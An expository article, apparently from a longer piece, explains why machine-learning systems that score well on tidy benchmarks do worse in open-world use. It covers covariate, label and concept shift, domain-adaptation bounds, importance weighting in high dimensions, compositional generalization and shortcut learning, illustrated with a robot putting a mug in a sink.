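# Why AI systems that do well on tidy tasks do worse in messy settings: distribution shift, distracting cues and open-world deployment

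## What changes when a task moves from a test to the world

Machine-learning systems often do well on a test with a fixed format but worse at the same task in ordinary use. The usual name for the cause is distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives in use follow a different probability distribution from the data it learned from. The term covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

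Engineers might train a robot to put a mug in a sink using several hundred demonstrations recorded in a laboratory. There, the mug is white and stands upright on a bare grey table with a steel basin to its left, and the lighting and camera position never change. The robot succeeds almost every time. The engineers then take it to a stranger's kitchen, where the mug is brown, has a spoon in it and stands between a kettle and a sugar bowl. Low sun comes in from one side, and a pan takes up half the sink. The owner puts her mugs in the dishwasher, but she is out and can't tell the robot this.

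*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system with this sort of job. The model, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a mobile robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. One of its tasks is putting the dishes in the sink. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) built on a pretrained vision and language model. Black and colleagues note that researchers still typically evaluate such models in surroundings that closely match the training data. Using the robot in a stranger's home is an example of open-world deployment, which means use in a setting whose possible conditions nobody listed in advance.

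Only some of the differences between the two rooms affect what the robot should do. The mug's position matters because the arm has to reach it, and the pan matters because it limits where the robot can put the mug down. The wallpaper, the brown glaze and the sunlight are incidental variables, meaning that each can change without changing the correct action. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) makes finer distinctions, sorting changes to a base task by whether they alter what the robot sees, what the instruction means or what the robot has to do. Different lighting alters only what the robot sees, while a mug at the far end of the counter also requires a different motion.

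Whether a variable is incidental depends on the instruction. Colour is incidental in "put the mug in the sink" but not in "put the brown mug in the sink". When the instruction names the colour, a colour change falls under both sight and meaning in the taxonomy. Changes of object can also be hard to classify. One change in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) replaces a book with a caddy, which alters both how the target looks and how a gripper can hold it.

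### The assumption behind ordinary training

The input $x$ is everything the robot receives at a given moment (camera images, its joint positions and the instruction), and $y$ is the correct response. The training distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair in the place where the engineers collect their data.

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the standard account of learning from such data. Inputs arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution $P(x)$. A supervisor answers each one according to $P(y\mid x)$, also fixed and unknown. The learning machine picks a function $f$ from some family, and a loss $L(y,f(x))$ measures how far its answer lies from the supervisor's. The aim is a low expected loss, or risk:

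$$R(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,dP(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this integral, because nobody knows $P$. Empirical risk minimisation puts the average loss on the $n$ training examples in its place, and picks the function that makes this average smallest:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))$$

Vision-language-action models are also typically trained in this way. Their developers look for the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable, given the observation and the instruction, and Vapnik counts this kind of maximum likelihood as a case of empirical risk minimisation.

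The substitution has a guarantee behind it. For yes-or-no classification, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every function in the family satisfies

$$R(f)<\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln(2n/h)+1\right)-\ln\eta}{n}}$$

Here $h$ is the VC-dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, which measures the family's flexibility. When $n$ is large compared with $h$, the square root is small, and a low training error implies a low risk. But $R(f)$ is the risk under the same $P$ that produced the training examples. Ten thousand more demonstrations at the grey table would shrink the square root but barely change how well the robot does in the kitchen. Setting some of those demonstrations aside as a test set does not help either, because such a test is in-distribution and the kitchen is out-of-distribution.

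Statisticians knew about this difficulty well before machine-learning researchers named it. People who answer a survey may differ from the population it is about, and Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift*, gave sample surveys as one use for his method of weighting observations. He coined the term "covariate shift" for the paper's title; "covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. A 2006 workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, led to a book that brought the field's work together, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. In its preface, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) observe that textbook techniques assume identical training and test distributions, and they set out to drop that assumption.

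### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, while the risk that goes with a given habit stays the same.

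Label shift occurs when $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses diagnosis as an example. A disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same, and a model that learned the old frequencies will then predict the disease too rarely.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. In a kitchen with a dishwasher, a mug on a counter beside a sink looks much as it did in the laboratory, but the right action is different.

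These terms are not used consistently across papers. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives "prior probability shift" as another name for label shift. The knowledge-tracing paper uses the term "concept drift" and requires $P(x)$ to stay fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows cases in which $P(x)$ changes as well. Different kinds of shift also tend to occur together in practice. The stranger's kitchen has unfamiliar surfaces and a different mix of dishes, with more pans and fewer mugs. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common adaptation tasks, and he analyses a broader class that includes both.

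Under covariate shift, some inputs turn up more often in use than in training, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Storkey argues that this doesn't matter if the model has captured $P(y\mid x)$ correctly. It can matter when the model is too simple. A straight line fitted to curved data will follow the curve where the training points are dense and miss it elsewhere, and the points met in use may lie elsewhere. Shimodaira showed that for such a misspecified model the best weight for each training example, given enough data, is the ratio $P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. For a correctly specified model, it is best to leave the examples unweighted.

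In his closing comments to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Masashi Sugiyama argues against simply using a very flexible model and ignoring weights. He says that an overly flexible model has a large variance, so somebody still has to choose among models, and that the usual methods for estimating a model's error go wrong under covariate shift when the model is misspecified. For the mug, the more serious limit is that weighting can only emphasize examples that exist. *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that if an input can occur in use but has zero probability in training, the ratio would have to be infinite. Weighting the laboratory demonstrations cannot add one of a brown mug in low sun. A flexible model may also have learned a shortcut, a rule that relies on an incidental cue such as the grey table.

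*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. It concludes that the system needs a further round of learning, possibly with newly labelled examples. In the textbook's extreme case, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same, so nothing in them could reveal the switch. Any method for coping with shift therefore rests on some assumption about which shifts can happen. Storkey considers knowing which ones can to be the whole problem, and in open-world deployment that knowledge is missing.

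### Three things that "more contextual cues" can mean

People sometimes say that AI systems do worse in the world than on tests because the world contains more contextual cues. That can mean three things, all of which apply to the kitchen.

Moving a task from a test to the world can mean more items in a single input. A robot asked to fetch a mug may also see a kettle, a sugar bowl and a spoon, and may reach for the wrong one. A language model has the same problem when a question comes with ten documents and only one is useful. Distractors are cues in the input that are irrelevant to the task. A hard distractor resembles the needed item closely enough to be mistaken for it, as a sugar bowl with a handle might be mistaken for a mug.

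It can also mean that more conditions differ between training and use. Sunlight, a brown glaze and a lower camera add no object to the scene, and a photograph of the kitchen could even show fewer objects than one of the laboratory. They cause trouble because the training data never included that combination. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) treats lighting, backgrounds and distractors as one source of environment shift. *FP3* (2025), which presents a robot policy that uses three-dimensional input, tests distractors separately. It changes the lighting, the background or the camera view in some trials and scatters random objects around the target in others. The separation is useful because removing stray objects does not correct for a change in lighting.

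And it can mean that the task has requirements which nobody stated. Black and colleagues mention knowing which drawer to open, something a robot has to work out from prior knowledge about kitchens. The owner's dishwasher habit is a requirement of this kind, and so are the unwritten conventions of an office. Call the house rule $z$. The robot does not observe it, so the best it can do is average over the possible rules:

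$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

In the laboratory, the rule $z$ was always "mugs go in the sink". This home has a different rule, so $P(y\mid x)$, the distribution of the correct action $y$ given the scene $x$, is different too. Because the rule is hidden from the robot, this amounts to concept shift. If the owner leaves a note stating the rule on the counter, $z$ becomes part of the input. The correct action given both the scene and the note, $P(y\mid x,z)$, is the same in every house, so only covariate shift remains. The robot must handle notes, which it may never have seen, but its task no longer contradicts what it learned.

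These problems have different causes, and their remedies may conflict. Removing distracting information, or teaching the system to ignore it, helps against distractors. An unstated requirement calls for more information, which could come from a note, a question to the owner or a memory of the last visit. Variation in light and camera angle calls for training data that cover more of the conditions, or a model that depends less on them. A designer told only that the world has "too much context" could easily choose the wrong remedy.

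### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is one or more datasets with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare methods. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) cites ImageNet as perhaps the best-known benchmark in computer vision, with over 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes.

Benchmark designers remove incidental variables to make comparisons fair and scoring automatic. If one team tests its robot in a bright kitchen and another in a dim one, the lighting could explain the gap between their scores. A program can mark thousands of answers only if someone has decided beforehand which answers are right. That is easy when each item belongs to only one class, and much harder for a photograph of a real counter with a mug, a kettle and a spoon on it. A program can also check whether the mug ended up in the basin, but not whether the owner wanted it there.

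Even tests that vary the scene on purpose can keep it tidy. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* changes objects and positions in simulation, then screens the resulting scenes. A changed object must stay visible to the camera, rest within 2 cm of its settled height, touch no other object and stand within 18 degrees of upright. These rules remove broken trials, in which no robot could show what it can do, but they also remove scenes that a robot could encounter in a real kitchen, such as a mug lying on its side behind the kettle.

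These changes limit what the score can support, but they don't make it wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) expresses this as $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, meaning that a measured score $M(F)$ for a model $F$ supports a wider inference $I$ only together with further conditions $A$. In the mug example, $M(F)$ is the success rate at the grey table, $I$ is "it will work in customers' homes", and $A$ must include the assumption that those homes resemble the laboratory in every way that affects the robot. Repeating the test does not establish $A$. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can be reliable, returning the same score each time, while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

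Construct validity is how well the dataset and the metric represent the task. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe it as a problem that the field has long acknowledged but generally neglected. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity, and nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area.

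An average score also doesn't show where the failures occur. Suppose the conditions of use divide into groups, where group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the test and has a success rate $s_k$. The score is then $\sum_k\alpha_k s_k$. Say the robot succeeds 98% of the time in even light and 30% of the time in low sun, and 5% of the trials have low sun. Its score is 94.6%. In a west-facing kitchen where half of the washing-up happens at sunset, the same two success rates average to 64%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares change. Worst-group accuracy, here 30%, would have revealed the weakness. But it covers only the groups included in the test, and this test included no homes where mugs go in the dishwasher.

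## Why coverage shrinks as more variables are free to vary

Eight features of a kitchen might vary: the mug's colour and shape, the counter, the sink, the camera height, the amount of clutter, and the direction and brightness of the light. With five possible values each, they form $5^8=390{,}625$ combinations. If engineers collect 10,000 demonstrations and never repeat a combination, they cover 2.6% of the total. A ninth feature with five values cuts that to about 0.5%.

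The same demonstrations cover individual features much better than combinations of them. If the engineers spread the values evenly, each mug colour appears about 2,000 times, and each pairing of a colour with a counter about 400 times. A particular combination of four values appears about 16 times, and one of six appears less than once on average. A robot trained on these data would have seen each feature of the stranger's kitchen many times, but probably never that exact combination.

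Small losses also build up. Suppose that changing any one feature leaves 95% of the robot's successes intact. If ten features change and their effects are independent, $0.95^{10}$ of the successes remain, or about 60%. But if the same few awkward mugs cause the failures each time, 95% remain, and if each change causes failures in a different 5%, only half remain. The figure could be lower still if changes interact. For example, the robot may easily see a brown mug on a grey counter or a white mug on a brown counter, but barely see a brown mug on a brown counter.

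### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put a ceiling on how badly a trained classifier can do elsewhere. Their result covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a mug. The training data come from a source domain $S$, here the laboratory, and the classifier goes to work in a target domain $T$, the kitchen. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the share of wrong answers that a classifier $h$ gives in each. Then every $h$ in a family $H$ satisfies

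$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error in the laboratory, which ordinary training reduces. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in the family achieves. When concept shift reverses most of the answers, $\lambda$ is large and no classifier in the family does well in both places, so training on laboratory data alone cannot be expected to find a good one for the kitchen.

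The middle term measures how much the two sets of pictures differ:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\right|$$

This measure finds the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two places. One classifier might recognise mugs by their handles and another by their whiteness. In a laboratory where all the mugs are white, and nothing else is, they always agree. In the kitchen they disagree about every brown mug.

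To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. In the kitchen, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the kitchen at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ more often than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

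Ben-David and Blitzer's group chose this measure over a more familiar one, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that quantity reliably from a finite sample, and it counts differences that no classifier in the family could detect. The engineers can estimate the classifier-based measure from unlabelled pictures, as long as the family has a finite VC-dimension. They mark laboratory pictures 0 and kitchen pictures 1, then train a classifier of a suitable kind to separate them. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. Each additional feature that differs between the rooms gives this classifier more to use, so the divergence rises or stays the same.

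The bound is often loose because it allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the family, not just the one that training produced. A large neural network can probably distinguish bare grey tables from kitchens almost perfectly. If the family is that flexible, half the divergence is close to 1, and the bound allows for every answer in the kitchen being wrong. Yet a classifier that doesn't use the background might make no more mistakes in the kitchen than it does on the bare tables.

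### What no learner can guarantee

A cleverer method might also use unlabelled pictures from the kitchen during training. Earlier work had shown that such a method comes with a guarantee if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that both conditions are necessary, even under covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct answer. If either condition is missing, then for any learning method and any number of examples there is a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half its answers wrong.

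One of their constructions places inputs at equal small steps along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, whose correct answer is always "no", and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, whose correct answer is always "yes". The covariate shift assumption holds because each point has only one correct answer. The divergence is tiny for classifiers that split the line at a threshold, since any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of both sets. But the training data contain no information about the even-numbered points, whose answer could just as well have been "no".

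Nobody expects correct answers to alternate like this in a kitchen, but the construction shows how little covariate shift assumes when possible inputs far outnumber examples. The same input then rarely appears in both training and use, so almost any set of answers satisfies the assumption. A kitchen drawn at random from the 390,625 combinations has a 97% chance of being new to a robot with 10,000 demonstrations. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, but argue that it must rest on some further similarity between the two settings or on a few labelled examples from the new one.

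In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner made very strong assumptions about how the training and target settings relate, and also assumed that some classifier in a small family fits the target task. Even then, the total number of examples required grew without limit as the set of possible inputs grew. In some cases, most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

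### Importance weighting in many dimensions

Importance weighting, the correction that Shimodaira studied, multiplies each training example by $P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives two cases, one where this weighting fixes a classifier and one where it ruins it. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier must answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The training inputs are spread evenly over this range, and their correct answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which gets one training example in ten wrong.

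In use, every input lies above 0.9, so weighting discounts all the examples below 0.9 and moves the threshold to 1. If the right answer above 0.9 is still "yes", weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If it has become "no", weighting raises the error from zero to 100%. The second case, as described, violates the covariate shift assumption, but the assumption holds again if the training inputs are interleaved with the inputs seen in use, like the odd and even points. The learner receives the same data whether the right answer is "yes" or "no".

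Weighting has another weakness, which appears even if covariate shift holds and the engineers know the exact weights. Take $k$ independent variables, each Gaussian with variance 1. In training each has mean 0, and in use each has mean $d$. The weight for one variable is the ratio of the two densities:

$$w_j(x_j)=\frac{e^{-(x_j-d)^2/2}}{e^{-x_j^2/2}}=e^{\,d x_j-d^2/2}$$

Over the training distribution its average is 1. Since $\mathbb{E}[e^{tx}]=e^{t^2/2}$ for a standard Gaussian, its average square is

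$$\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]=e^{-d^2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{2dx_j}]=e^{-d^2}e^{2d^2}=e^{d^2}$$

The variables are independent, so the full weight is the product of the separate ones and the average squares multiply too:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{kd^2}$$

When a few examples have most of the weight, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over far fewer examples. That smaller number is the effective sample size. Elvira (2018) describes it in terms of the ratio between the variances of the plain and weighted estimates, and the usual approximation is $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The table shows this approximation for 10,000 training examples when each variable shifts by half a standard deviation ($d=0.5$). The last column gives the best possible accuracy at telling which of the two settings an input came from, when half the inputs come from each.

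| Variables that shift | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Median weight | Accuracy at telling the settings apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 7,788 | 0.88 | 60% |
| 10 | 12 | 821 | 0.29 | 79% |
| 40 | 22,026 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 94% |

Half a standard deviation is a modest shift, and with one variable it reduces the effective sample size by less than a quarter. With 40 variables, half of the examples have a weight below 0.007, while about a dozen of the 10,000 have weights above 100. The effective sample size of 0.5 means that a handful of examples determine the result, though the value isn't literally possible because the formula is an approximation.

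*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) relates the mean squared weight to the effective sample size and to several measures of distance between distributions. According to the lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods*, the error of a weighted average falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the dimension. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved learning guarantees for weighting that hold whenever the mean squared weight is finite. In the example it is finite for every $k$, but when it reaches 22,026, a guarantee that depends on it is of little use with 10,000 demonstrations.

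Statisticians who study medical treatments from existing records have the same difficulty. They compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, and they need similar people in both groups. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, examine a condition called strict overlap. Given everything on record about a person, the probability that he or she received the treatment must stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. For two groups of equal size and $p$ uncorrelated variables with variance 1, this forces the groups' means to be close:

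$$\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left|\mu_0^{(j)}-\mu_1^{(j)}\right|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the average difference can be at most 0.84 standard deviations for 10 variables and 0.42 for 40. The groups could correspond to the laboratory and the kitchen, and then a typical shift of half a standard deviation is already too much at 40 variables. (Gaussian variables fare even worse: unless their distributions are identical, strict overlap fails at any $p$, because the ratio of the densities has no limit in the tails.)

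The usual remedy is trimming, or dropping the cases that have no counterpart in the other group. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases left after trimming is at most the error rate of the best classifier for telling the groups apart, divided by $\eta$. In the Gaussian example with $\eta=0.1$, at most 57% of the cases remain with 40 variables and at most 6% with 100.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more variables usually makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but makes overlap less plausible. For example, the owner's note about her dishwasher supplies the missing rule but makes the input less like anything in the laboratory.

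### When one variable at a time is enough

The count of 390,625 is based on eight separate, equally relevant features, but real features often vary together. If the time of day had five values and determined four of the eight features, the number of combinations would fall to $5\times5^4=3{,}125$, and 10,000 demonstrations could cover them all. The same exception applies to the overlap result. D'Amour and colleagues find that the groups can still differ greatly under strict overlap if the variables are so strongly correlated that a few underlying factors account for nearly all of their variation.

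Many features also make no difference to the right action. D'Amour and colleagues say that the groups need not overlap in every variable if the outcome depends on the variables only through some summary in which the groups do overlap. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) builds this into its definition of a test, which divides the factors behind each input into task-relevant and task-irrelevant ones and requires new combinations of only the relevant ones. If three of eight features were irrelevant, 3,125 combinations would again remain. Only a learner that ignores those three features benefits from this reduction, and a low training error does not show that it ignores them.

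The engineers need the fewest conditions when the features' effects do not interact. They could record one baseline scene, then change one feature at a time through its four other values, which takes $1+8\times4=33$ conditions. If each change shifts the correct response by the same amount whatever the other features are, adding the separate shifts gives the response for all the remaining combinations. Some robot researchers collect data this way. Interactions raise the number of conditions, but it can still be far below 390,625. Allowing every pair of features to interact, as the brown mug and brown counter do, takes 481 conditions, and allowing every group of three to interact takes 4,065.

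Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a version for classifiers. They assume that every value of every attribute appears in training but some combinations do not, and that the way attributes produce an input stays the same. They also assume that the log-probability of an input is a sum of one term per attribute, apart from a normalising constant. Their running example is a set of bird photographs with two attributes, the type of bird and the background. Training includes landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. The missing combination follows by arithmetic on the attribute labels:

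$$(\text{waterbird, land})=(\text{landbird, land})-(\text{landbird, water})+(\text{waterbird, water})$$

A learner can reach any combination that it can write as such a sum with coefficients adding up to 1, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that it cannot in general reach any others. Under these assumptions, with $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, $2c(md+d\log d)$ randomly chosen combinations are enough to reach all $d^m$ with probability above $1-1/c$. For eight attributes with five values each and a 90% probability, the formula gives about 960, but this is only a rough indication because the theorem requires $d$ to be sufficiently large.

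Ordinary training does not use this structure. A model trained to name the whole combination learns to give zero probability to combinations it has not seen. Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from the training data of several benchmarks and averaged the results. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.0% on the bird photographs and from 68.0% to 7.5% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. With a method that has the additive structure built in, it fell much less, from 86.0% to 78.7% on the bird photographs and from 74.7% to 58.7% on MultiNLI. The structure helped on real data, which may not fit the assumption exactly, but it did not fully make up for the missing examples.

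A model's internal representation also has to keep the features separate. An image model converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear rule then computes the answer from it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that a rule that correctly identifies a feature in familiar combinations may fail on new ones. If the embedding is a sum of parts, one for each feature value, two combinations per value are enough to learn a rule that works for all combinations.

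Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a converse for features with two values. They suppose that a linear rule, fitted by standard training to any permitted small set of combinations, must work on all the others and give the same probabilities whichever set it learned from. The embedding $z$ must then have the form

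$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i}$$

where $u_{i,c_i}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ at its value $c_i$. The directions in which different features move the embedding must also be at right angles. Changing the mug's colour then moves the embedding by the same amount on every counter, and does not affect a rule that identifies the counter. The requirement of identical probabilities is an idealisation, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could fall short of this form and still handle many new combinations.

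Existing models partly match this additive form. In pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of this kind explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the embedding, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different features had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models closer to the additive form were also more accurate on combinations held back from training, but this correlation across models does not establish that making a given model more additive would improve it.

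The data must also let the learner tell the features apart. Suppose every white mug in training stands on a grey table and every brown mug on a wooden one. No sum of those two combinations gives a brown mug on grey, so the learner can't separate colour from table, and ten thousand more demonstrations of the same two scenes would not change that. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) similarly proposes that if the training facts leave a learned relation undetermined, repeating them should not settle it, and the learner needs a new fact. For the mugs, one new combination is enough under the additive assumption. Once the engineers add white mugs on wood, the learner can work out brown on grey from the other three combinations. It still could not work out a blue mug on either table, because the training data contain no blue mugs.

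## How models come to rely on incidental cues

Suppose every mug in the training pictures stands on a grey table and every other object stands on a wooden one. A classifier can then identify the mugs by their shape or by the table, and both rules will score equally well on an in-distribution test.

The table rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate another in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with this layout, but no better than guessing when location no longer matched shape. It could instead have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules fit the training images, and nothing in those images shows that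 people would want the shape rule. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the location rule, so the result depended on the type of network as well as the data.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, and using any feature that helps predict the label lowers it. Nothing in the procedure identifies which features will still predict the label elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network may learn to use grass to predict "cow" and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that bigger datasets don't remove the opportunities to rely on such cues, because many of them come from regularities in the world. A larger collection of cow photographs, for example, also contains more photographs with grass.

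### A worked example with *k* cues

Let $y$ be $+1$ if the object is a mug and $-1$ if it isn't, with both equally common. The relevant feature $x_0$ could be a measurement of the object's shape. The incidental cues $x_1,\dots,x_k$ could be the table, the lighting and so on:

$$x_0=y+\varepsilon_0,\quad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_0)=\frac{1}{2.25};\qquad x_j=0.5\,y+\varepsilon_j,\quad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_j)=1$$

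The noise terms are Gaussian and independent. The shape measurement averages $\pm1$ with a standard deviation of $1/1.5$, so its sign gives the right answer with probability $\Phi(1.5)=93.3\%$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. A single cue is right $\Phi(0.5)=69.1\%$ of the time.

For a feature with mean $\pm\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two labels is $2\mu x/\sigma^2$. Independent features contribute separately to the total, so the best classifier for the training distribution adds these terms and takes the sign. Without the common factor of 2, its score is

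$$s=2.25\,x_0+0.5\sum_{j=1}^{k}x_j$$

For a mug, this score has mean $2.25+0.25k$. Its variance is also $2.25+0.25k$, which gives a training-distribution accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{2.25+0.25k})$.

In use, let each cue average $0.5\,r\,y$, with the same noise as before. Then $r=1$ reproduces the training conditions, $r=0$ makes the cues uninformative and $r=-1$ reverses them. The weights stay as they were, so only the mean of the score changes:

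$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.25+0.25\,rk}{\sqrt{2.25+0.25\,k}}\right)$$

| Number of cues | Training distribution | Cues uninformative in use | Cues reversed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 81.6% | 24.2% |

Engineers who compare these classifiers on an ordinary test will choose the one with 16 cues, which makes less than a tenth as many errors as the one that uses shape alone. Once the cues stop being informative, it makes nearly three times as many errors as the shape-only classifier. Each cue has less than a quarter of the weight of the shape measurement, but together the 16 cues supply 4 of the 6.25 points in the average score. More training data would not help, because the formula describes the best classifier that unlimited data could produce.

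The size of the drop also depends on how many cues change at once. If only one of the 16 reverses, accuracy is still 98.9%. If half of them reverse, it is 81.6%, the same as when all of them become uninformative.

The classifier uses the cues because shape alone leaves 6.7% of the answers wrong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a real case, a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink. But a classifier that helps make the diagnosis would not have the marks to go by.

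### Why models use cues that they don't need

Models also rely on incidental cues when the relevant feature is sufficient by itself. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

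Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature, split by a single threshold, and up to 249 complex features, each split into five bands. Any one of these features was enough to determine the label. They then shuffled the values of some features among the examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features had no effect. When the simple feature was absent, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

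The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In another experiment, the simple feature alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%, so here the bias reduced accuracy even on the training distribution.

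These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that harmful cues in real data tend to be simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work used constructed data because the field has no general definition of a "feature". They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for a model than another's.

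Models also rely on incidental cues for reasons other than simplicity. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study tasks where a straight boundary on the relevant feature separates the classes perfectly, while the cue is usually but not always right. Linear classifiers still use the cue, for two reasons.

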